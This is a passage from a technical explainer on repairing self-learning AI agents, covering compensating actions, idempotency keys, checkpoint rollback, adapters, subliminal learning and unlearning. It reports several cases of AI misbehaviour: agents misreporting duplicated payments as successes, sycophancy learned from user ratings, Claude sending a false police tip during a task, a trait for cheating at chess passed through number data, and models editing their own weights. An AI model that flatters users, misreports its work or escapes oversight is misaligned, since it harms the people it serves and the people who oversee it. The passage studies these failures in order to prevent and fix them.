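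#### Clearing is not the same as rebuilding

Emptying the cache can also erase messages the model still needs. In an older application built on the model ChatGLM2, deleting a message left it in the cache. When Zhang and colleagues emptied the cache instead, the software sent the model only the latest message, and the model failed all six tasks that depended on earlier ones. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation removed the deleted message and let the model complete all six tasks.

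Session tools can also put the fault back into memory. When a user rewinds a session in Google's ADK, the log keeps the rewound messages for later analysis, according to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*. Zhang and colleagues found that one component read this full log when saving long-term memories and saved rewound messages in six of nine test histories. The retailer should therefore keep memory writes blocked for every chat that was open during the fault until it has repaired or closed that chat. Google also advises against rewinding an active session, so the retailer should pause the chat first.

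### What no replay restores

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring something an agent has changed. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A private file can meet all three conditions only if nobody has edited it since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later work. Merging the old and new versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

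A refund usually fails the second condition because the money is in the customer's account. A message fails the third as soon as someone reads it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Restoring the model's session would not have withdrawn the tip. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

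Actions like these may be common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools and put 115 in their most severe class, which includes anything meant for outsiders. The ratings are rough. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with 75, and rated most of the others as harder to undo.

#### Compensating actions

When exact restoration is impossible, the operator can take a compensating action, which offsets the original one. The idea comes from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into smaller transactions, each with its own compensating operation. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems based on such recovery methods. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent.

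The order of reversal matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the retailer's agent opened a store-credit account and paid a refund into it, the retailer has to recover the credit before closing the account.

Compensation doesn't erase what happened, and sometimes it is unfair. A customer who relied on the agent's answer and returned the goods would reasonably object if the retailer reclaimed the refund. The retailer should probably let those customers keep the money and write to anyone who received the wrong answer but hasn't returned anything yet.

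To find these customers, the retailer needs a link from each refund to the memory that justified it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, recommends such links so that an operator who finds a bad record can list the outside actions it led to. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed provided any kind of rollback.

### How to replay without repeating an action

Replay can itself do harm. If the retailer restores a chat to a point before a refund, the agent has no record of paying it and may pay again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank transfer. All ten restored sessions sent the money twice, while none of the ten sessions without a restore did.

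The bank's safeguard rejected any transfer that reused a reference number. But the model generated a new number after each restore, so the bank treated the second transfer as new. A restored session can also contain a one-time approval that the agent has already used. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones.

To avoid repeating actions during replay, Yao and colleagues treat tools that only read data differently from tools with lasting effects. A read-only tool can run again on a saved copy of the environment or return its recorded result. For a tool with lasting effects, the software simulates the call and uses the call's identifier to prevent a second real one. Zheng and colleagues propose a further check, not yet built or tested, for calls that the model words differently the second time. Another model would compare the new call with the log.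 If the purpose is the same, the software would return the old response without acting. If the recipient or purpose has changed, it would block the call until someone approves a new branch.

In the retailer's case, the repaired agent might not request the refund, because it now applies the 30-day limit. But the refund has already been paid, which could confuse the agent when it next looks up the order. The retailer should add a note to the session that the refund was a mistake and that the customer may keep it. The session will then differ from the twin, but it will match what happened.

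#### Giving each payment one key

A live agent can also repeat an action after a network failure. If a payment service doesn't answer a refund request, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services with such failures. The strongest models checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. They duplicated it in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way, because the check found nothing.

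Li proves that checking alone can't ensure a job is done exactly once unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. Until a slow request arrives, the agent can't tell it from a lost one. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must eventually send another, and if the first was only slow, both take effect.

To prevent duplicate actions, the agent can attach an idempotency key to each request and reuse that key when it retries. The service carries out only one request per key. Making keys available for every action reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either left the key off its first request or changed it when retrying. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so their reports are a poor way to find duplicates.

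Keys work only if the service supports them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on twelve tasks in which the confirmation went missing. Retrying without keys caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three tasks used services that recognised them, though those three had no duplicates.

The retailer's software should build each key from the order number and the type of payment. If the model generates the key, it may generate a different one after a restore, as it did with the bank's reference numbers.

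The retailer can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that holds them back until it has checked the agent's whole task. If the retailer held refunds until the end of the day, it could cancel any that a faulty session had requested. The check would still need the correct refund policy from a source other than the agent's memory, or it would approve the late returns too.

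## Rolling back the weights

If the retailer's 45-day conversations also went into a training run, cleaning up the memory store and the open chats won't be enough, because the updated weights may also produce the 45-day answer. The simplest remedy is to load the weights from before that run. The retailer then has to decide how far back to go and what to do about everything the model has learned since.

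### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback of a deployed model is the one OpenAI carried out in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its system prompt to reduce the harm |
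| Monday, April 28 | Began a full return to the previous version |

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. It moved free users back first. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes an April 29 post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that paid users were still waiting.

The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Several reward signals score each answer, and the model learns to produce answers with a high combined score, so adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone,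 but if thumbs count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal in a similar way, and that signal had been limiting flattery.

The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one measure, so this one probably had the same blind spot as the training. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

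OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

Going back to the old version provides good evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery, but it doesn't identify which change was responsible. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. To find out, it would have had to retrain the model with one change left out at a time, and it has not described doing so. Without knowing the cause, it could not remove only the faulty part, so the rollback also removed the fresher data. This was a small loss because the update was only a few days old.

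### Which checkpoint to return to

OpenAI had an obvious version to return to, but a company that retrains its model every few hours has hundreds of candidates. It could use the search described earlier to find the first bad version and then restore the checkpoint just before it, though that checkpoint may already contain the beginnings of the fault.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a version is sound. In the earlier example, sound versions got 2% of returns wrong, and the retailer called a version bad if it failed 10 or more of 200 runs. A version with a true failure rate of 4%, twice the normal rate, would still pass 72% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the sound version would fail about 20 times and the other about 40, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The retailer should therefore test the version it expects to roll back to on many more runs than the versions it tried during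 the search.

Companies that train large models from scratch have long had to choose restart points, because training sometimes produces a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it.

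Later work suggests that loss spikes have a more complicated cause than bad data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that text with long repeated sequences often accompanied spikes, and that filtering it out made them rarer on average. But the same sequence could trigger a spike with the data in one order and not after a reshuffle. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports experiments in which going back and skipping the high-loss data only postponed the problem, which suggests that the weights and optimiser state were already unstable. The method in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) fits this explanation, since it skips the affected update but mixes the same data back in later.

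A restart point can be too late even when it comes before the visible failure. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training run for a 375-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint saved about every 250 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, before the spike, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed within a few steps of it. Training got past that point after the team went back to step 196,000. New spikes followed, and the software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 worked. The team deliberately left the software without a retry limit so that repeated failures would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

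The retailer can use the same method, although a wrong refund rule is much harder to notice than a loss spike. It can train an isolated copy of the candidate checkpoint on ordinary conversations, leaving out the suspect ones, and see whether the fault grows. If it does, the retailer should try an older checkpoint.

Learned habits can also build up over a long time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The company investigated further only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. By the time it had found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. Rolling back to the latest version without complaints would therefore have been a poor choice.

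### What a full return discards

Suppose the retailer updates its weights every five hours and notices a fault ten days after it began. In that time it has produced:

10 × 24 / 5 = 48 versions

Going back to the last clean version discards 48 updates, even if only one of them was bad. Under the storage schedule suggested earlier, the retailer keeps only one checkpoint a day from that period. The nearest clean checkpoint could therefore be up to four versions older, and going back to it would discard as many as 52 updates.

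It is worth measuring how much those updates helped before trying to save them. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Cursor's Composer 1.5 among users and found that live training increased how often the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If the retailer's gains are similar, it might reasonably discard the updates and let the model learn again from new conversations. That would be harder to accept if the fault took six months to surface, because rolling back would discard six months of updates.

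### Retraining without the faulty part

A more precise method is to load the clean checkpoint and repeat the later updates without whatever caused the fault. The retailer leaves out the conversations that caused it or, if the scoring program was at fault, corrects the program and scores the same conversations again. This is the closest an operator can come to building the hypothetical twin that never had the experience. If training takes one hour of each five-hour cycle, repeating 48 updates takes two days.

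The result won't match the twin exactly, because the recorded conversations came from the faulty versions. Cursor tries to train each version on conversations that the same version produced. Jackson and colleagues warn that using another version's conversations makes this kind of training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a rerun, the first update uses suitable data, but the mismatch between the conversations and the repaired model probably grows as that model becomes less like the old one. The retailer should run its tests at several points during the rerun and stop if the results get worse.

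Resuming can also go wrong without warning. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of errors in training software, found five cases in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint but training continued with no error message. The differences were in the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each adjustment), the position in the data, the optimiser's step count and part of the model itself. To catch such problems, the retailer can first rerun a short stretch of training with the original data and check that the loss follows the old log.

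Restarting without the optimiser's data needs more care. The K2-Horizon team deliberately discarded this data when it switched to a new training mixture, then raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps to help the model stabilise.

#### Dividing the data in advance

Retraining is cheaper if the operator has limited how far each piece of data can spread. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

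1. The operator divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models share nothing during training.
2. Within a shard, the model starts with one slice of the data, then trains on two slices, then three. The software saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
3. To answer a question, all the models give an answer and the majority wins.
4. To remove an item, the operator finds its shard, loads the checkpoint from before its slice, and retrains that one model.

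With *S* shards, removing one random item takes about 1/*S* of the original work. Slicing saves less. Each round of training covers all the slices so far, so the last rounds are the longest, and the operator nearly always has to repeat them. With *R* slices, the average share of the work to repeat is:

2/3 + 1/(3*R*)

Slicing makes removal at most 1.5 times faster on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing one item should be about 30 times faster than full retraining.

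The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 18 random items fall into about 12 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, with accuracy falling by less than 2 percentage points. Beyond about three requests per shard, the advantage disappears. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points when any of the model's top five guesses could count as correct. Starting every model from one already trained on public data reduced such losses. In a test with ten shards, accuracy then fell by about 4 points for the top guess and by less than 1 point for the top five.

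SISA would suit the retailer badly because all twenty models would have to process every customer's message, and a majority vote works for labels but not for freely written replies. Work on the method still concentrates on images, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). If all the late-return conversations were in one shard, the other nineteen models would outvote the 45-day rule, but they would also outvote anything useful learned only from that shard.

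Slicing is easier to adopt, because a model that trains on conversations in the order they arrive, with regular checkpoints, already has something like one shard with many slices. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want removed. The retailer could train last on conversations in which staff made an exception, so that removing one would require repeating only the end of the run.

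#### Adapters that come off

An adapter offers another way to keep some learning separate. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for the usual kind, called LoRA:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is a table of the model's original weights, which training doesn't change. *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables that training fills in. Their narrow side has length *r*, called the rank, and *α* sets how strongly they affect the model. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The operator detaches the adapter by dropping the second term, which leaves exactly *W*₀.

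Detaching an adapter works as long as no later training depends on it. Suppose the retailer trains one adapter in March that makes the model too generous. In April it trains a second, with the first still attached, that makes the model stricter to compensate. If the retailer then detaches only the March adapter, the added strictness remains and the model may refuse valid returns. Some operators merge an adapter into the main weights and keep training, which leaves no separate part to remove.

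In either case, the retailer has to restore the model to its state before the March adapter and repeat the April training. To avoid this, it could train each month's adapter separately on the same original model. It could then remove any one of them without retraining the others, but none could build on what the others had learned, and adapters trained separately may interfere with each other when used together. Training a new adapter for each month or data source is probably a good arrangement if the lessons are largely unrelated.

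### How the fault can come back

Even after its weights are restored exactly, a model can relearn the fault from material that the bad version left behind, most obviously the agent's memory. If the retailer restores the model but leaves the notes unchanged, the model reads that the refund window is 45 days and tells customers so. Once learning is back on, those conversations go into the next update, and within hours the rule is in the weights again. OpenAI saw a milder form of this problem with GPT-4o. Users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that they did so generally.

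The retailer should therefore repair the memory store before it lets the restored model learn. This is manageable because the retailer can use the version records to find every note the 48 discarded versions wrote.

The other source is text that the bad model generated. OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins spread partly this way. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage its playful style also favoured creature words. OpenAI then found many such words in the model-written examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. It also gave GPT-5.5 a temporary instruction against the habit.

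#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A word filter works for goblins because anyone can see them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
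2. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The trait can be more serious than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, adjusted a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating habit. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5%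 of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the instructions in training and testing differed. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions it had trained on, but in 12.9% with no instructions. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) both report transfer when all the weights are trained, so adapters can't fully explain the effect.

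Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer between different models, though usually far less. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

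This is a problem for anyone repairing a model, because the restored checkpoint and the faulty versions are closely related. If the retailer deleted every mention of 45 days from the faulty versions' replies and trained the checkpoint on the rest, the checkpoint might still become more generous. It is uncertain whether this would happen in practice. The experiments trained student models to imitate a teacher model's output, often using the probabilities behind each word as well as the words. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the words, one of the harder skills they tested did not transfer. None of the experiments tested a single wrong fact such as a refund window.

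The precaution takes fairly little effort, though. When rerunning any training that copies examples, the retailer can keep what customers and staff wrote and have the clean model write new replies. That loses the customers' reactions to the old replies, so it won't work for training that depends on those reactions.

### Models that edit their own weights

All of this assumes that weights change through training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that changes them directly. The model receives its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It writes short programs that alter chosen weights, tests the result on more problems, and decides whether to keep the change. The researchers blocked ordinary training methods. The model submitted edits in three of eight sessions and gave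 up in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new mathematics problems. Smaller models from the same family made no edit or broke themselves.

The researchers also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows in one table of the copy's weights with strong random noise, and the copy could then solve no mathematics problems. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found that the largest weight in one table was 1,397 times the typical size, and wrote a program that capped extreme values in that table and 19 others.

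| Test | Damaged copy | After the repair | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0% | 33.0% | 58.5% |
| Clicking the right item on a screen | 0% | 89% | 93% |

Across six sets of image questions, the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy, although the model had tested its repair only on text. This is impressive, but loading a saved checkpoint would have restored everything, whereas the repair left values in the damaged rows that bore no relation to the old ones. The repair also changed too much, since capping only the faulty table would have brought the mathematics score to 55.0%. A refund rule learned from polite conversations would not leave the obvious outliers that noise this strong does.

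For record-keeping, these edits have an advantage over training, because each is a short program that a person can read. Fan and colleagues write that a change can be "taken back like a commit", meaning a saved change in a software project. That is true only if someone has saved the old values. One of the model's edits weakened a single direction *u* in a table of weights:

*W*′ = *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

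Since *u* has length 1, a second program can reverse this, apart from rounding errors:

*W* = *W*′ + (0.05/0.95) *uu*ᵀ*W*′

Capping can't be reversed in this way. If the cap is 0.1, weights of 5 and 10 both become 0.1, and the original values can't be recovered from the edited file. The operator should save every table an edit will change before running it, and keep the old values with the program, the test results and the name of whoever approved the change. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each new version for safety as well as task performance, then having a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

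An operator would also have to change its emergency procedures. The model's most successful sessions took a few hours on a single graphics processor, without any training system. Pausing the retailer's training runs would not stop an agent that could do this, so the files that hold the weights need the same protection as the logs. Instead of a batch of conversations, an investigator looking for a cause would have to search the practice problems the model saw, the programs it wrote and the tests it relied on, all of which can disappear when the session ends.

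## Removing a learned strategy from the weights

The retailer may not have a usable checkpoint to restore. Suppose live training has taught its model to grant whatever customers ask for, because that earns good ratings. The model now approves late returns, offers discounts and waives delivery fees. This habit may have grown so slowly that even the oldest saved checkpoint has some of it. Or perhaps the only clean checkpoint is eight months old, and the retailer no longer has the conversations needed to repeat the training since then. In either case, it may make sense to keep the current model and train the habit out of it.

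Developers can try to remove a learned strategy from the weights with unlearning methods. Researchers developed most of these methods to remove facts, private data or dangerous knowledge, so there is much less evidence about how well they remove strategies.

### What to forget and what to keep

Most methods need two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe the usual goal as making this total as small as possible:

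*J* = *λ*₁*F* + *λ*₂*K* + *γD*

*F* is high while the model still shows the unwanted material, and *K* is high when the model does badly on the retain set. *D*, which some methods leave out, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The other three numbers determine how much each of these terms counts.

A fact is fairly easy to put in a forget set because a limited number of questions will bring it out. Even so, it is unclear which related statements count as part of the fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

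A strategy has no fixed content. The same habit can lead to a late refund, an unearned discount or a waived fee, and each of these could be the right decision in other circumstances. A refund on day 40, for example, is a mistake unless a supervisor approved it. So the retailer can't just collect every conversation in which the agent was generous.

It also has to choose between two goals. The first is to remove the influence of particular conversations, so that the model matches one retrained without them. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this first goal. The second is to stop a behaviour, whatever taught it, so that the model follows a stated policy. If the remaining conversations also reward generosity, a model retrained without the chosen ones will still be too generous, and the retailer will keep paying for late returns even though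 the first goal has been fully met.

The retailer cares about the behaviour, so it should write down the policy first and choose the forget and retain sets to match it. The retain set needs near misses, such as a return on day 29, an exception that a supervisor approved and a discount that the shop really offers. Without them, the model could satisfy the forget set by refusing everyone.

### The main methods

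Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training for the forget set, raising the loss so that each step makes those answers less likely:

*J* = −*L*(forget)

The loss is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, so it has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the probability is 1%, and 9.2 when the probability is 0.01%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this damages its other abilities. Gradient difference counters the damage with ordinary training on the retain set:

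*J* = −*L*(forget) + *αL*(retain)

If *α* is too low, the model loses useful abilities. If it is too high, the habit survives.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the missing limit directly. It compares the current probability of a forget-set answer, *p*, with its probability before unlearning began, *p*₀:

*J* = (2/*β*) × average of ln(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*)

This can't fall below zero, so training gains less and less by pushing an answer further down. Compared with gradient ascent, each example's effect on the weights is multiplied by

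2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀

This factor starts at 1 and, with *β* = 0.5, falls to 0.18 by the time the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was. Operators usually add a retain term here too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers:

*J* = |*a*(forget) − *cu*|² + *α*|*a*(retain) − *a*₀(retain)|²

Here *a* is the activations at a chosen layer and *a*₀ is those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction *u*, at a distance set by *c*, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. The second term keeps the activations for retain-set text as they were. Scrambled answers are fine if the aim is to remove knowledge of weapons, but they are much less useful to the retailer, whose agent still has to give customers sensible answers about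 late returns. Gradient ascent and NPO have a milder form of the same problem, since they push the model away from the wrong answer without training it towards the right one.

Another approach treats a training run as an arrow from the old weights to the new ones, called a task vector, and subtracts it:

*τ* = *θ*(after) − *θ*(before)

*θ*(new) = *θ*(now) − *λτ*

*θ* is the full list of weights, and *λ* sets how much of the change to remove. Suppose one weight was 0.50 before the harmful update and 0.56 after it, and later training has raised it to 0.60. Subtracting the whole change gives 0.54, which keeps the later gain of 0.04. This is only an estimate of what the weight would have been without the harmful update, because the later updates would have been different too. If the retailer doesn't have both checkpoints, it can train a copy of the current model on the forget set to strengthen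 the habit, then subtract the resulting change from the current model's weights.

Finally, the retailer can correct the reward and keep training. The aim is to make this as large as possible:

*J* = average of *R*′(*y*)

where *y* is an answer the model gives and *R*′ is the corrected score. This teaches the model what to do instead, but it can only reward things that the model actually does. Say that *R*′ gives 1 point for refusing a late return and −1 for approving it, and that the model refuses a share *q* of them. In a simple model with only these two choices, the push towards refusing is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.09 if the model refuses 10% of late returns, but only about 0.001 if it refuses 0.1%. A model that almost never refuses should first train on some refusals written by staff.

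| Method | What the operator needs | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A forget set | General decline if training runs too long |
| Gradient difference | A forget set and a retain set | Loss of abilities that the retain set doesn't cover |
| NPO | A forget set, the original model's probabilities and usually a retain set | Similar but milder, though it may also remove less |
| RMU | Both sets and access to activations | Nonsense on topics close to the forget set |
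| Task vector | Two checkpoints, or a copy trained on bad examples | Loss of whatever else the update taught |
| Corrected reward | A new scoring program and tasks that bring out the habit | Overcorrection, such as refusing valid returns |

All six change the weights, so an operator that rents its model can use them only if the provider allows it.

The damage can be almost as large as the benefit. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. At the gentlest setting, gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%, and on the retain set from 65.5% to 54.0%. NPO lowered accuracy on the retain set by less than one point, but on the forget set by less than three. They also tested up to 100 unlearning requests in a row. With some methods and settings, the model then failed on both sets,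 and in the worst cases further training did not restore it. The damage is therefore likely to add up for a retailer that unlearns something every month.

No method is clearly best overall. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes a matched comparison in which RMU suppressed the target more strongly than a variant of NPO but ranked lower once the score also included privacy and general ability. The survey also cites evidence that removing something narrow can make a model misbehave more broadly, and a fixed set of ability tests may not detect this.

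### Removed or only hidden?

A model can stop showing what it learned without losing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They divided a collection of unrelated facts into five groups and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups contained no clues to the fifth, any correct answers beyond guesswork had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They measured:

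recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). Allowing more damage to the model's other abilities did not help much.

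The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a separate, later round of training. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. This is mildly encouraging for the retailer, whose model also learned its bad habit late. But the result comes from a single collection of facts, and the test doesn't work for habits, for the same reason Deeb and Roger say it doesn't work for capabilities such as coding: practising some examples improves performance on the rest.

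Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that hidden knowledge could return even after unrelated training. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which the original model scored 64.4%. For comparison, they used DPO, an ordinary safety method, to train a version to refuse such questions.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after brief training on ten unrelated examples |
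|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

By this measure, unlearning was not clearly better than teaching the model to refuse. With RMU, adjusting the model's activations without changing any weights also raised the score to 64.7%, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

More recent work by Xu and colleagues supports this. In their tests on Yi-6B, a version of gradient ascent that also kept the model's answers on the retain set close to the original's lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the setting. One further round of training on the forget set raised it to about 77%. Training on the forget set brought the material back fastest, but training on unrelated text also worked, more slowly. Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting lasts and whether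 the model's other abilities survive. They found lasting removal without wider damage exceptionally hard to achieve, and report a single case that seems to qualify.

Researchers usually describe this kind of retraining as an attack, but a self-updating agent does it as part of normal operation. If the retailer's model retrains on customer conversations every few hours, each update could unintentionally bring back a habit that unlearning had only hidden.

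#### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave correctly without having fully lost what it learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output until the two were almost indistinguishable. When both models later trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

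The repaired model in this experiment behaved like its twin at first, and the difference appeared only when both resumed learning. Judging a repair by comparing the agent with its hypothetical twin can therefore miss such a difference. If the agent is going to keep learning, the comparison has to continue through some of that learning too.

The team's remedy was distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output. A student that started from random weights and learned from a teacher that had gone through unlearning picked up the wanted abilities but not the ones still hidden in the teacher. In some tests, the student relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

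Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Damage a copy of the result by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's output.

The second step uses this formula:

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*)*θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*

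*N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. With *α* = 0, the copy is unchanged. With *α* and *β* both at 1, it starts again from random weights. A higher *α* makes the removal more durable but requires more training afterwards. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much compute. Researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would require checking all of it.

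These results came from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, UNDO also made the removal of hazardous knowledge more durable, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on a general knowledge test. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged copy too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Even 60% of the cost of building a model is far more than most businesses can afford, and they start with a model that somebody else has trained. A more realistic option for the retailer might be to use that original model as the student. The retailer would train the current model to unlearn the habit, then train the original to copy the result on ordinary customer conversations. The student would never have had the habit, and could pick up much of what the current model has usefully learned. But the two models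 would be closely related, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a hidden trait may pass between related models, so the retailer would have to test whether the student had picked up the habit.

### Habits that survive in some situations

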